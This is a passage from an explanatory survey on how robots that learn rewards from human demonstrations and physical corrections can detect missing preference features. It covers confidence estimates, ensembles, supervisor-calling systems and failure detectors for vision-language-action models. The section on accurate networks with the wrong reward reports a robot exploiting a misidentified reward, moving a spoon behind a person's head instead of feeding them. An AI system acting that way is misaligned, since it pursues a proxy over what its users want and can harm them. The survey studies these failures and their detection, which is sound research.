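A designer who had calibrated the threshold ε only on perfect demonstrations might have set it at 10, and the robot would then have raised a false alarm about a feature it knew and had correctly identified.

In the second clear case, participants had to keep the robot's hand away from their bodies to avoid spilling coffee on their clothes. For the example demonstration, the robot had low confidence under every weight vector and favoured none of them. Combining all 12 demonstrations moved even more of the probability to the lowest β values, so the robot became more certain that it could not explain what it was being taught. If β had been fixed at a high value, the robot could have become more certain of a wrong goal instead.

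These results support the method but don't measure how reliably it works as an alarm. Bobu and colleagues judged the outcomes from the shape of the robot's belief and did not apply a threshold to each demonstration, so they report no rate of false or missed alarms. For the body case, they show one individual result and the combined one, but no count like the 10 out of 12 for the laptop. They also chose these two cases to be unambiguous. In two harder cases from the same study, β was misleading, in one because of a correlated feature and in the other because people found the feature awkward to demonstrate.

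## Detecting a missing aspect from a physical push

After a demonstration, a robot has time to compare every θ with every β, but a push arrives while the arm is carrying the cup. If the robot takes minutes to interpret the push, the cup will be on the table before it has learned anything. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) puts the time available at milliseconds to seconds. Ideally, the robot would plan its motion while treating θ as a hidden part of the world's state. However, the paper notes that solvers could not find exact solutions to such problems within a second even for a toy example with four state dimensions, and a seven-joint arm with three features has 17.

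Bobu and colleagues therefore have the robot first estimate β from the push without considering θ, and then use this estimate to decide how far to change θ.

### What a robot usually learns from a push

Many robot arms respond to a push much like a spring. They give way, and when the person lets go they return to the planned path. Losey and colleagues argue that this wastes information, because people often push a robot when it is doing something wrong. To learn from the push, the robot needs to know what path the person would have preferred, but it has felt a force only at one moment. It fills in the rest by bending its plan:

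τ_H = τ_R + μA⁻¹u_H.

Here τ_R is the planned path and τ_H the bent one. The push u_H is a list of torques (twisting forces), one for each joint, and is treated as zero except at the moment the person pushed. The number μ sets how far the path bends. The matrix A⁻¹ spreads the bend over neighbouring points, so the path curves smoothly while its start and end stay in place.

The robot then works out how much the bend changed each feature, Δφ = φ(τ_H) − φ(τ_R), and moves the weights in that direction:

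θ_new = θ + α · Δφ.

The learning rate α sets the step size. Bobu and colleagues use a minus sign here because their robot minimises cost. If the bent path runs closer to the table, the weight on distance from the table goes down, and the robot plans a lower path for the rest of the task. Losey and colleagues derive this rule by finding the θ that most favours the bent path over the planned one, with a penalty for moving far from the current estimate. In their simulations, the rule performed about as well as a much slower and more complete solution.

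But the rule changes the weight of every known feature that the push happened to affect. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, give the example of someone dragging a robot's arm away from a laptop. The drag also moves the arm away from the table's edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture, so the robot can account for the drag and still learn the wrong preference.

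Losey and colleagues suggest updating only one feature per push, roughly the one that changed most. This helps if the owner meant to lower the cup and accidentally tilted it as well. But if she wanted the cup farther from her body and the robot has no feature for that distance, it still has to choose from its own list, so it learns one wrong thing instead of several.

The ordinary rule also ignores whether an easier push would have had the same effect. The underlying model assumes people dislike effort, but the effort term doesn't depend on θ, so it drops out when the robot looks for the best θ. Bobu and colleagues base their estimate of β on this term.

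### Measuring wasted effort

To simplify the problem, assume that the person decides in two steps. She first chooses the features she wants the path to have, then looks for a push that produces them. θ doesn't matter in the second step, because every push she is choosing between leads to the same features and therefore the same reward. The pushes differ only in effort, |u|², the sum of the squared torques. According to the Boltzmann model, she will probably choose a push that takes little more effort than necessary.

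The robot searches for u*, the smallest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount:

minimise |u|² subject to φ(τ_R + μA⁻¹u) = φ(τ_H).

It then compares the person's effort with this minimum:

β̂ = k / (2λ(|u_H|² − |u*|²)).

Here β̂ is the estimate of β, k is the number of action dimensions (seven for an arm with seven joints), and λ is the weight on effort in the model of the person. The difference in the brackets is the effort that, as far as the robot can tell, achieved nothing.

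The formula gives the β that makes the observed push most probable. Bobu and colleagues replace an integral over all possible pushes with a bell-curve approximation around u*. The log-probability of the push is then, apart from a constant,

(k/2) · log β − βλ(|u_H|² − |u*|²).

The first term grows with β, and the second falls in proportion to the wasted effort. The sum is largest at β̂, where the two slopes cancel. Since θ doesn't appear, the robot solves only one small optimisation problem, over seven torques, instead of comparing every θ with every β.

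Suppose λ is 1 and the owner, who wants the cup lower, presses almost straight down with |u_H|² = 10. The smallest push with the same effect on the robot's features has |u*|² = 9.5, so β̂ = 7 / (2 × 0.5) = 7. Now suppose she pushes with the same effort to move the arm away from her body, and the arm also dips slightly towards the table. A light downward push with |u*|² = 2 would have produced the same dip, so β̂ = 7 / (2 × 8), or about 0.44.

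She probably wouldn't have pushed sideways if she had only wanted the dip. Four fifths of her effort went into something the robot's features don't measure. She may have pushed clumsily, or she may have been correcting an aspect the robot doesn't know about.

The formula counts wasted effort in absolute terms, not as a share of the push. If the features change in proportion to the force, the same two pushes can therefore score very differently when the owner pushes harder or more gently:

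| Push | Her effort | Smallest equivalent effort | β̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost straight down | 10 | 9.5 | 7 |
| Almost straight down, twice the force | 40 | 38 | 1.75 |
| Mostly sideways | 10 | 2 | 0.44 |
| Mostly sideways, a tenth of the force | 0.1 | 0.02 | 44 |

A firm push in the right direction can seem harder for the robot to explain than a gentle push in a direction it doesn't understand. One gentle push does little harm, because it changes the known features by only a tenth as much as the firm push does, but the harm from a series of them could add up.

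In practice, Bobu and colleagues compute β̂ separately for each known feature, because people tend to change several features by accident when they push. For the distance to the table, u* is the smallest push that would have changed that distance as much as the person's push did, whatever it did to the other features. The computation grows only linearly with the number of features, and the robot can do it in parallel.

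Separate estimates also help the robot detect missing aspects. If it had seven independent features and required u* to match all of them at once, the only push that did so would generally be the one the person gave. She would then never appear to waste effort, so the robot would never notice that an aspect was missing. The disadvantage of separate estimates is that a push meant to change two known features can look wasteful for both. If the owner presses the arm down and away from the laptop, with half of |u_H|² = 10 going to each aim, β̂ is only 0.7 for the table and 0.7 for the laptop, although the robot knows about both.

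### From β̂ to a smaller update

The robot has to decide how low β̂ must be before it distrusts a push. Bobu and colleagues introduce a variable E instead of setting a threshold. E is 1 if the robot's features explain the push and 0 if they don't. The robot never observes E, but it can use β̂ to estimate the probability that E is 1.

This requires labelled examples. The researchers asked people to correct a particular feature, so they knew for every push whether that feature was on the robot's list. They computed β̂ for each push, then fitted one chi-squared distribution (a skewed curve for positive quantities) to the values for E = 1 and another to the values for E = 0. During the task, the robot starts with even odds that E = 1 and updates them using Bayes' rule. If a β̂ of 0.44 is four times as common among poorly explained pushes as among well explained ones, the probability that E =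 1 is 20 percent.

These examples also keep the scale of β̂ from affecting the resulting probability. Doubling λ, for instance, would halve both β̂ and the values in the examples.

The robot combines this probability with the size of the feature change. If E = 1, the person chose the new features because they suit her θ. If E = 0, she changed them by accident, and the robot treats them as random noise around the features of the planned path. The update becomes

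θ_new = θ + α · w · Δφ, with w = P₁L₁ / (P₁L₁ + P₀L₀).

P₁ and P₀ are the probabilities of E = 1 and E = 0 given β̂, and L₁ and L₀ measure how likely the observed feature change is in each case. The weight w is the probability that the robot can explain the push, given both β̂ and the observed feature change. The robot follows the ordinary rule at w = 1, which amounts to assuming that every push is about something it knows, and leaves θ unchanged at w = 0.

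Take α = 0.1 and a push that brings the path two units closer to the table. The ordinary rule changes the table weight by −0.2. If w is 0.2, the weight changes by only −0.04. (L₁ itself depends on the new θ, so the robot has to solve the equation numerically.)

The width of the noise model's distribution needs careful tuning. If it is very wide, any particular feature change has a low probability density, and if it is very narrow, every real change lies far out in the tail. In both cases L₀ approaches zero and w approaches 1, so the robot learns from every push. The robot also learns almost as much as under the ordinary rule from a push that accidentally has a very large effect on a known feature, even when β̂ is low. Bobu and colleagues recommend tuning the width on the labelled pushes until poorly explained ones barely change θ and well explained ones change it normally, but they have no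 automatic way to do this.

After each update, the robot plans a new path. The researchers wanted the whole cycle to run 60 times a second, but their planner was slower, so once the robot registers a push, it ignores further forces until the new plan is ready. The person keeps pushing for a moment, feels the arm change course, and lets go.

Bobu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot whose only adjustable preference is distance to the table. When a person pushes the cup down, both rules bring the table weight close to its correct value of 1. When the person tries to keep the cup upright, the ordinary rule keeps changing the table weight and the arm's path oscillates. The scaled rule changes the weight far less because β̂ is low, and the path stays smooth.

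Oscillation can also happen because a person pushes too hard. *StROL* (Mehta, Meng and colleagues, 2023) describes a case in which such pushes make the arm alternate between avoiding a pitcher and approaching it. To address this, StROL changes the learning rule before the robot goes into use. It simulates people with various preferences who push imperfectly, and trains a neural network to add a correction to the ordinary update so that as many of these pushes as possible bring θ closer to its true value. The designer has to supply a distribution of likely preferences and a model of how people push, but StROL beat the other methods even when only one of the two was available and accurate.

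StROL addresses clumsy teaching, but not a missing aspect. Mehta and colleagues assume that some θ in the robot's space matches the person's preferences, and they train the robot to converge on it. When a feature is missing, no such θ exists. StROL was not designed for this case and might make it worse by helping the robot settle quickly on one of the preferences its designer expected.

### Pushes recorded from twelve people

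To test whether β̂ separates the two kinds of push, Bobu and colleagues recruited 12 people who had not been in their demonstration study. The JACO arm carried a cup along a fixed path without learning anything. The researchers asked each participant to correct the cup's distance from the table, its distance from the person, or its orientation, with a single push per run.

They then calculated what β̂ would have been if the robot had known about only some of these features. A downward push counted as well explained when they included the table feature and as poorly explained when they removed it. This let them compare the two conditions using the same pushes.

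β̂ was significantly higher for well explained pushes (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017). The values for poorly explained pushes lay close to zero, while those for well explained pushes had a higher average and varied widely, because some people push more skilfully than others. The poorly explained pushes also changed the robot's known features by a noticeable amount, so a robot using the ordinary rule would have learned something from them.

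This difference between averages doesn't show that the robot can classify a single push. The F value implies that the distinction explained only about 2 percent of the variation in β̂ that the test had not already accounted for. That figure may understate how useful β̂ is, because a few nearly perfect pushes can produce enormous values that dominate the variation. But Bobu and colleagues don't report how often the robot would have mistaken a clumsy push for an unknown aspect or missed an unknown aspect. The scaled update makes such mistakes less harmful, because an uncertain robot learns a little from a push instead of fully accepting or ignoring it.

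### Learning while people push

In the second study, Bobu and colleagues let the robot learn during the task. They recruited 12 people aged 18 to 30 from their campus. Ten had technical backgrounds, and none had experience with this arm. They used a two-by-two design to compare the ordinary update with the scaled one, both when the robot knew the feature that needed correcting and when it didn't.

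| Task | What the robot does wrong | Does the robot know this feature? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries the cup too high above the table | Yes |
| 2 | Carries the cup too high above the table | No |
| 3 | Holds the cup at the wrong angle | Yes |
| 4 | Holds the cup at the wrong angle | No |

Each participant did all four tasks with both learning rules, in random order and without knowing how either worked. The researchers first showed them the robot's faulty path and then the path they should teach it. After a practice round, participants did two recorded rounds, for a total of 192 recorded runs. In tasks 2 and 4, the researchers also told participants to correct any other unwanted changes they saw.

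The main measure was regret, the difference between the features of the path the robot followed and those of the path it should have followed. The scaled update significantly lowered regret when the robot lacked the relevant feature (p = 0.001), but made no significant difference when the robot had it (p = 0.9991). The researchers had hoped for the second result, because a robot that discounts pushes might also ignore good ones. With only 12 people, the study could have missed a small increase in regret.

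They also measured how far θ travelled during learning. It travels farther when a robot learns something and then has to unlearn it. The distance was significantly shorter with the scaled update in tasks 2 and 4 (p = 0.0025), but the difference was again not significant in tasks 1 and 3 (p = 0.1584).

Participants also reported less unintended learning with the scaled update (p = 0.0046) when they rated statements such as "I had to undo corrections that I gave the robot" on a seven-point scale. But they didn't report that the robot completed the task better (p = 0.348) or understood them better (p = 0.46).

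Bobu and colleagues compared their method only with the rule that updates every feature at once. Losey and colleagues' rule of updating one feature per push also reduces unintended learning, and it needs neither β̂ nor labelled examples. We therefore can't tell from the study how much of the benefit this simpler rule would have achieved.

The choice of missing features also made the test easier. The researchers had calibrated β̂ on pushes that corrected table distance, distance from the person and cup orientation, and they then hid two of these features from the robot in tasks 2 and 4. In a kitchen, the missing aspect will usually be one that nobody has collected examples of. β̂ may still be low for such a push, because the calculation of wasted effort uses only the features the robot has, but the researchers didn't test that.

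### Whether people push as the model assumes

β̂ depends on people not pushing harder than they need to. When Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, examined the related assumption that people trade precision against effort, they found no earlier work that had tested it on corrections. They asked 60 people to supervise an arm placing coloured shapes into matching holes, and to correct it whenever they saw fit. Each person watched 64 attempts. For some participants, the arm was set to succeed by itself in 75 percent of attempts, and for others in only 25 percent.

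Corrections made with more effort were more precise, which supports the general assumption but doesn't show that people choose the smallest push for a given effect, as β̂ requires. With the less competent robot, the relationship between effort and precision was significantly weaker when the arm exaggerated its movements to make its goal obvious than when it took short, efficient paths, so a calibration based on one robot's behaviour may not carry over to another.

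Wang and colleagues also found that people often withheld necessary corrections from the less competent robot and were more likely to give unnecessary ones to the more competent robot. They had predicted the opposite. A robot that lacks an important feature will make repeated mistakes, so people may push it less often, even though it needs those pushes to detect the problem because β̂ provides no information without them.

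The timing of a push may also be informative. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, point out that methods like that of Bobu and colleagues focus on what a person does after deciding to intervene. Using 876 corrections from 120 people, Wang and Fitzgerald trained models on the robot's behaviour before the push, after it, or both. Behaviour before the push was especially useful for predicting corrections, and behaviour after it for inferring the person's goal. The study did not try to detect missing features, but it suggests that a robot using only β̂ overlooks part of the evidence.

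People in a home will also be less certain of what they want than the participants in the 2020 study, who had just watched the correct path. An owner who is still deciding may push in ways that look inefficient for every feature, including the one she later chooses. Bobu and colleagues fixed the objective to measure the robot's errors against a known answer. They also kept the objects and the person in the same places and assumed that the robot knew exactly where everything was.

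Even when β̂ correctly indicates a missing aspect, the scaled update only stops the robot from learning something false. In task 4, the robot still cannot represent the cup's angle, so it returns to holding the cup wrongly once the person lets go. This may be why participants noticed fewer unwanted changes but did not feel better understood. Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a poorly explained push contains information the robot should use, and they start from a low β̂ to find out which feature is at fault. The robot can also respond to a low β̂ by asking for new teaching. A single push is rarely enough to teach the missing feature, as Bobu and colleagues acknowledged in 2018, because it provides very little data compared with the number of things the robot might be missing.

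## Warning signals from neural networks

Situational confidence works because a robot with three features can explain only some demonstrations. A network that learns a reward directly from camera images can fit almost anything a person shows it, so the robot seldom gets a warning from a poor fit. The network also has far too many weights for the robot to compare their possible values on a grid. Researchers instead train several networks on the same data and check whether their predictions agree.

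### How an ensemble measures unfamiliarity

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, gave a simple recipe. They start each network from different random weights, show it the training examples in a different order, and recommend five networks by default. Each network m outputs a prediction μₘ and a variance σₘ², which estimates how far the true value will scatter around that prediction. For M networks, the combined prediction and variance are

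μ* = (1/M) Σ μₘ and σ*² = (1/M) Σ (σₘ² + μₘ²) − μ*².

The combined variance equals the average of the networks' own variances plus the variance of their predictions around μ*. The second term measures how much the networks disagree.

Suppose five networks each predict the reward for a path for the coffee cup, and each estimates a variance of 0.04 for its prediction. On a path like those in the training data, they predict rewards of 3.9, 4.0, 4.0, 4.0 and 4.1. The mean is 4 and the combined variance is 0.044, nearly all of it from the networks' own estimates. On an unfamiliar path, they predict 1, 2, 3, 6 and 8. The mean is still 4, but the combined variance is 6.84, of which 6.8 comes from disagreement between the networks. Training pushes the networks towards the same predictions where there are data, but elsewhere their random starting weights can lead to different ones.

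Many systems use only the spread of the predictions and leave out the σₘ² terms. On a toy curve with 20 data points, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this represented the uncertainty less well than networks that also predict a variance. They also expect an ensemble to do better than Bayesian averaging when none of the models is true, because it combines the models instead of seeking the single best one. That is encouraging for a robot that is missing a task aspect, but it concerns the quality of the predictions, and they concede that it isn't obvious when or why an ensemble should give good estimates of uncertainty.

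### From disagreement to misalignment

Bobu and Peng describe the reasoning for using ensembles to detect misalignment. If identically trained networks disagree on an input, the input is probably unlike the training data (out of distribution), so the learned representation is misaligned.

Disagreement among the networks is reasonable evidence of unfamiliar input, but unfamiliar input doesn't imply misalignment. If the owner buys a red mug or draws the curtains, the networks may disagree even though what she wants hasn't changed, and the robot then raises a false alarm.

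Missed alarms are a bigger problem. Suppose the cameras point at the table and never show the owner. Each network then gives the same output for two paths that differ only in their distance from her, because both paths produce the same input, so disagreement between the networks cannot reveal that distance matters. If her position had affected her teaching during training, the networks might have learned larger values of σₘ², but clumsy teaching would have the same effect.

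Suppose the cameras do show her, but she always stood beside her laptop during training. All five networks may learn to rely on the laptop, and then they will still agree when she walks to the other side of the room. If some had learned to rely on her position instead, the five scores would diverge, which would warn the robot. An ensemble can therefore reveal this kind of confusion only if its networks have learned different things. Training them alike makes that less likely, and different starting weights don't guarantee it.

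### Accurate networks with the wrong reward

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) showed that a wrong reward can fit preference data well. In preference-based learning, a person picks the better of two trajectories, and a network learns a reward that predicts these choices. In this study, a program that knew the true reward made the choices. The researchers trained networks on 52,326 comparisons for each of three simulated tasks, tested them on new comparisons, and then trained a robot to maximise the learned reward.

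| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the training trajectories approached the mouth from the front. The network should have learned to reward a smaller distance between spoon and mouth, but it learned to reward a smaller signed difference between their positions. Both shrink as the spoon approaches from the front, but the signed difference becomes negative and keeps falling as the spoon moves behind the head. The robot therefore received more reward for moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head than for feeding them.

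Tien and colleagues also removed an aspect from the network's input. In a version of the feeding task where the network received all the relevant information, the robot succeeded 97 percent of the time. When the network received no information about the food, success fell to 4 percent, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth and spilled the food. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99 percent of the time without that information, so the learned reward caused the failures.

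The main results come from single networks, so we can only infer what an ensemble would have done. It might well have flagged the spoon behind the head, because training included few such positions and five networks could easily have scored them differently. But the warning would have come only when the robot tried that path, after it had learned the wrong reward. Even a late warning seems less likely when the food is hidden, because spoon positions close to the mouth are familiar from training and the network's input doesn't show whether the spoon is full.

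A robot could instead try to stay close to its training data. When Tien and colleagues added a penalty for straying from that data, performance got worse because the penalty gave the robot something else to exploit.

A robot can also use its uncertainty to choose which questions to ask. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) tested this in small grid worlds in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*. In some of these, an agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The ripples die down when it stops, so in runs that end at the goal, calm water predicts success. Asking for the pairwise comparisons expected to be most informative often did no better than ordinary preference learning. In the simplest task it scored 7.3 on average, against 12.9 for the ordinary method. A method that placed each new run in a full ranking of earlier runs scored 18.1 and had the highest average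 in five of the six tasks. Chen and colleagues repeated each experiment only five times and describe their statistical evidence as not particularly strong. With any of these methods, comparisons can distinguish the goal from the calm water only if the agent stops somewhere else in at least one run.

### Calling a supervisor

Roboticists have mostly used ensembles for the more modest purpose of deciding when a person should take over. In interactive imitation learning, a robot copies a person's actions and hands back control when it needs help. An earlier system, EnsembleDAgger, based this decision on how novel the robot's situation was. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) argue in *ThriftyDAgger* that novelty isn't enough, because some familiar steps, such as moving a fork close to someone's mouth, leave little room for error.

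ThriftyDAgger calculates two numbers at every moment, novelty and risk. Novelty is the variance among the actions proposed by an ensemble of policies trained on resampled demonstrations, averaged over the components of the action. Risk is 1 − Q, where Q is another network's estimate of the probability that the robot will reach its goal from its current state, discounted for the time it takes. The robot calls the supervisor if either number exceeds its threshold.

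The supervisor limits how often the robot may ask for help, for example to 1 percent of time steps. For a 1 percent limit, the robot sets each threshold at the 99th percentile of the values from states it has already visited. It returns to working alone when its proposed action is close to the supervisor's and its risk is below the median of earlier risk values.

Hoque and colleagues tested ThriftyDAgger on a simulated arm that had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. After training, the robot succeeded without help in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 when the person decided when to intervene during training and 24 when there were no interventions. Removing either novelty or risk reduced the number to 49. With a supervisor on call, the robot succeeded in all 20 attempts. In a study with ten people who each supervised three simulated robots, ThriftyDAgger averaged 9.2 completed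 tasks per session, against 5.1 for the next best methods, and asked for fewer interventions.

These results show that the robot can tell when it may fail at a task whose goal it has been given. The system assumes access to a function that checks whether the goal has been reached, and it estimates risk against that function. If the owner also wants the ring not to scrape the cylinder, a robot that scrapes it on every successful run will still report low risk. The budget also makes it harder to read a call as a sign of misalignment. The thresholds are percentiles, so about 1 percent of the states the robot has visited will exceed each of them, however well or badly it understands the task.

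Comparing the person's action with the robot's comes closer to providing evidence about the person's goal, since a person with a different goal will often act differently. But ThriftyDAgger makes this comparison only after the person has taken over, and uses it to decide when the robot should resume control.

### Uncertainty in vision-language-action models

Newer robots often run on a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Planners built on language models can choose among a few named actions and ask when several seem plausible. Some vision-language-action models instead produce a long string of tokens that encodes the robot's next movements. For each token, the model computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary.

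Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025), in *INSIGHT*, used these probabilities to predict when a robot needs help. They took four measures for each token from a model called π₀-FAST:

- the entropy of the probabilities, which is high when they are spread over many tokens;
- the negative log-probability of the chosen token;
- an estimate of the ambiguity in the data;
- an estimate of the gaps in what the model has learned.

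Entropy is 1.39 when four possible tokens are equally likely, and about 0.17 when their probabilities are 97, 1, 1 and 1 percent. A small transformer, a network suited to sequences, takes the measures for all the tokens in one step and outputs a probability that the robot needs help.

The researchers recorded 160 runs of four toy-kitchen tasks, such as lifting a carrot or putting a pot in the sink. They labelled a step as needing help if the proposed action didn't contribute to the task. For comparison, they set a simple threshold on entropy with conformal prediction, a method that uses labelled examples to limit how often the robot misses a step that needs help. They then repeated the test on 469 runs with moved or unfamiliar objects.

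| Test | Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar set-ups | INSIGHT | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Familiar set-ups | Entropy threshold | 0.32 | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| Changed set-ups | INSIGHT | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Changed set-ups | Entropy threshold | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.56 |

Precision is the share of calls for help that were justified, recall is the share of steps needing help that the method caught, and F1 combines the two. INSIGHT was much better in familiar set-ups. In changed set-ups, it missed more than half of the steps that needed help. The threshold caught more of those steps, but only by raising many false alarms.

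Step-by-step labels take a lot of work to produce, so Karli and colleagues also trained a version using only whether whole runs succeeded or failed. It rarely interrupted a good run, but in familiar set-ups it caught only 18 percent of the steps that needed help, and in changed set-ups only 10 percent.

The labels define the need for help in terms of progress on the instructed task. A robot that reaches for the wrong vegetable would count as needing help, so INSIGHT could learn to catch this mistake if the token probabilities reflect it. But the labels would not teach it to interrupt a robot that lifts the carrot too close to its owner, because that robot is still making progress.

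### Heading confidently for the wrong object

These models often pursue the wrong goal, even when the instruction is clear. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) tested four models by changing the object named in the instruction while leaving the familiar scene as it was. Depending on the model, the robots still went for the original object in 86.5 to 98.3 percent of trials, and for the newly named one in at most 13 percent. They often completed the old task.

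*What Can One Sentence Fix?* (2026) sorted the failures of two vision-language-action models on 90 simulated tasks. Task misunderstanding accounted for 47 percent of the failing instructions in one model and 50 percent in the other. For example, when asked for the middle bowl, the robot took the bowl in the middle of the camera image rather than the middle bowl in the row on the table. In another 25 and 22 percent, the robot picked the wrong object for other reasons. The robot reached the right target but misjudged how far or how hard to move in only 23 and 22 percent.

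A monitor that looks for hesitation or unusual input may miss many of these failures. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) measures how unusual the model's internal features are and checks whether successive action plans agree where they overlap. It is practical because it needs no examples of failure. But a robot moving smoothly towards a familiar object may have ordinary features and consistent plans even if its owner asked for a different one.

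Detectors that learn from labelled failures have a better chance of catching a wrong aim. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network, VLA-TuG, on the internal activity of two vision-language-action models. They used only the part of each failed run before the failure, so that the detector would learn what precedes a mistake. In one demonstration, the robot was told to put the largest bowl in the left compartment of a drainer. The detector raised an alarm while the robot was heading for the right-hand compartment, which was wrong at least relative to the written instruction. After a nudge to the left, the robot completed the task.

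The broader results are less impressive. Podolinsky and colleagues score a detector by the share of failures it catches in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40 percent. Random alarms would score roughly 20 percent. VLA-TuG scored about 68 percent on simulated tasks it had trained on and 39 percent when the test required an entirely new skill. SAFE, an earlier detector, scored 30 percent on the new-skill test. On a real robot, VLA-TuG scored 48 percent on known tasks and 26 percent on a new one, almost the same as SAFE.

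The researchers also chose alarm thresholds that limit false alarms and missed failures together. If a share π of runs fail, the detector catches at least a share β′ of the failures in time, and it flags at most a share α′ of the successful runs, then the probability that an alarm is justified is at least

πβ′ / (πβ′ + (1 − π)α′).

If a detector flags 60 percent of failed runs (β′) and 20 percent of successful ones (α′), 75 percent of its alarms are correct when half of all runs fail, but only 25 percent are correct when one in ten fails. A robot that usually does well can therefore produce mostly false alarms, even with a fairly good detector. Both limits held in every certified test on known tasks. On new tasks, the limit on false alarms held in only 40 to 86 percent of certified tests, depending on the target. The mathematical guarantee depends on new runs resembling the ones used to set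 the threshold.

*RoboThink* (2026) separates the two problems of executing the right goal badly and acting on an instruction that isn't what the user wants. The paper assigns both to a reasoning agent, such as a vision-language model, that watches the robot and explains what went wrong. Such an agent might guess that most people don't want hot coffee carried close to their bodies, but it would still be guessing about the robot's owner. If the agent notices a wrong goal late, correcting the instruction may not be enough, because the policy can follow a new instruction only from familiar states, and states partway through the wrong task are usually unfamiliar.

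## Noise, correlated aspects and badly learned aspects

A robot can conclude from a low β that its features explain a demonstration poorly, but not why. Bobu and Peng describe three ways the robot can misinterpret β. The person may have demonstrated carelessly, even though the robot knows everything she cares about. The robot may have the right feature but have learned it too poorly to use it in a new situation. Or β may be high when it should be low, because a feature the robot knows happens to fit behaviour that the person chose for another reason.

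### A careless teacher or an unknown preference

In the three-path example, the owner chose x₃ because it is farthest from her body, and the robot gave 99.9 percent probability to β = 0. Suppose her brother now teaches the robot. He only wants to protect the laptop, but he is on the phone and leads the arm along x₃ without looking. The robot sees the same path, so it ends up with the same belief. If it asks about a missing aspect, it raises a false alarm with the brother, but if it attributes x₃ to carelessness, it misses the owner's preference.

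Repeated demonstrations can help distinguish carelessness from an unknown reason. Suppose a careless person picks each of three paths a third of the time, while another person always prefers one path for an unknown reason, and that path is equally likely to be any of the three. Each has a one-third probability of choosing x₃ first, so a single demonstration of x₃ doesn't favour either explanation. After that, the person with a reason will always choose x₃ again, while the careless person will do so only a third of the time. Each repetition therefore triples the odds of an unknown reason, and five demonstrations of x₃ favour it by 81 to 1.

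Bobu and colleagues' method doesn't use this evidence, because it has to represent both kinds of person with β = 0. At β = 0, five demonstrations of x₃ are as likely as any other sequence of five paths, so the robot ends up almost equally sure of β = 0 whether the demonstrations agree or contradict each other. A designer could add a check for consistency, but people can be consistent for reasons unrelated to what they want. Someone with a stiff shoulder, for example, may lead the robot's arm along the same awkward path every time.

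### A known feature that people demonstrate badly

Bobu and colleagues found a case of this in their 2020 study. They asked their 12 participants to keep the cup close to the table, and the cup's distance from the table was one of the robot's three features. This feature is summed over every point of the path, so the best path takes the cup straight down and then moves it along just above the tabletop. Most participants lowered it gradually instead.

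A smooth, natural movement can score more than three times as badly as the best one. Suppose a cup's path has ten points and starts 90 centimetres above the table. If the cup comes down in even steps of 10 centimetres, its heights above the table at those points add up to 450 centimetres. If it reaches the table in two steps of 45 centimetres and stays there, they add up to 135.

For the one demonstration that Bobu and colleagues show in detail, the robot favoured several weight vectors that emphasised the table, but none stood out. After all 12 demonstrations, it gave a high probability to the right weights, with a reasonably high β. If each demonstration had favoured the table by only 1.5 to 1 over the next best hypothesis, all 12 together would have favoured it by about 130 to 1.

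When participants kept the cup away from their bodies, combining the demonstrations had only made the robot more certain of a low β. So in this study, more data distinguished a feature that people found awkward from one that the robot lacked. This method may work less well in a home, where one or two people give all the demonstrations and are likely to repeat their own mistakes.

Whether the robot learned the right thing is also debatable. With all its weight on the table feature, it would lower the cup immediately, which most of its teachers had not done. Bobu and colleagues treat the demonstrations as noisy because they had told the participants what to care about, though they acknowledge that the mathematical optimum may not match what people consider the best behaviour. The robot's feature could also have been a poor version of what people mean by "close to the table". If so, the lack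 of a clear answer after one demonstration was a valid sign of a problem, and the extra demonstrations removed that sign without improving the feature.

Bobu and Peng say that collecting more data is an expensive remedy and would not suit a robot that has to decide in real time from a few observations. They recommend better models of how people make mistakes.

### Separating blind spots from slips

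*A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues, 2021) models an observer who watches an actor, which may be a person or a machine, and jointly infers which features the actor cannot perceive and how often it acts at random. The actor fills in each missing feature with an assumption and chooses the best action for the world as it imagines it, but sometimes acts at random instead. Blind spots lead to mistakes in particular situations, whereas random slips can happen anywhere, and the observer uses this difference to tell them apart.

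In one test, a simulated agent had to collect green objects and avoid red ones on a ten-by-ten grid. It couldn't see colour, assumed every object was green, and took a random action 10 percent of the time. From 100 observations, the model assigned 70 percent probability to the correct answer, that the agent could perceive its distance from the object in both directions but not the object's colour.

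The model was much worse at estimating the noise. Its estimate was 40 percent, the highest value available, because a high noise level can account for almost any mistake. Including noise still helped. When the agent acted randomly 30 percent of the time, a version that assumed almost no noise attributed many of the resulting mistakes to blind spots the agent didn't have. For a robot watching a person, the equivalent error would be a false alarm about a missing aspect.

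The coffee robot could not use this model as it stands, because Ramakrishnan and colleagues assume that the observer knows every relevant feature, the best action in every situation and which of the actor's actions were errors. In the kitchen, the robot is both the observer and the one with the blind spot, so it could not use the model to discover a feature that nobody has given it. An engineer who knew the task well could use the model to examine the robot.

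### What behaviour alone cannot show

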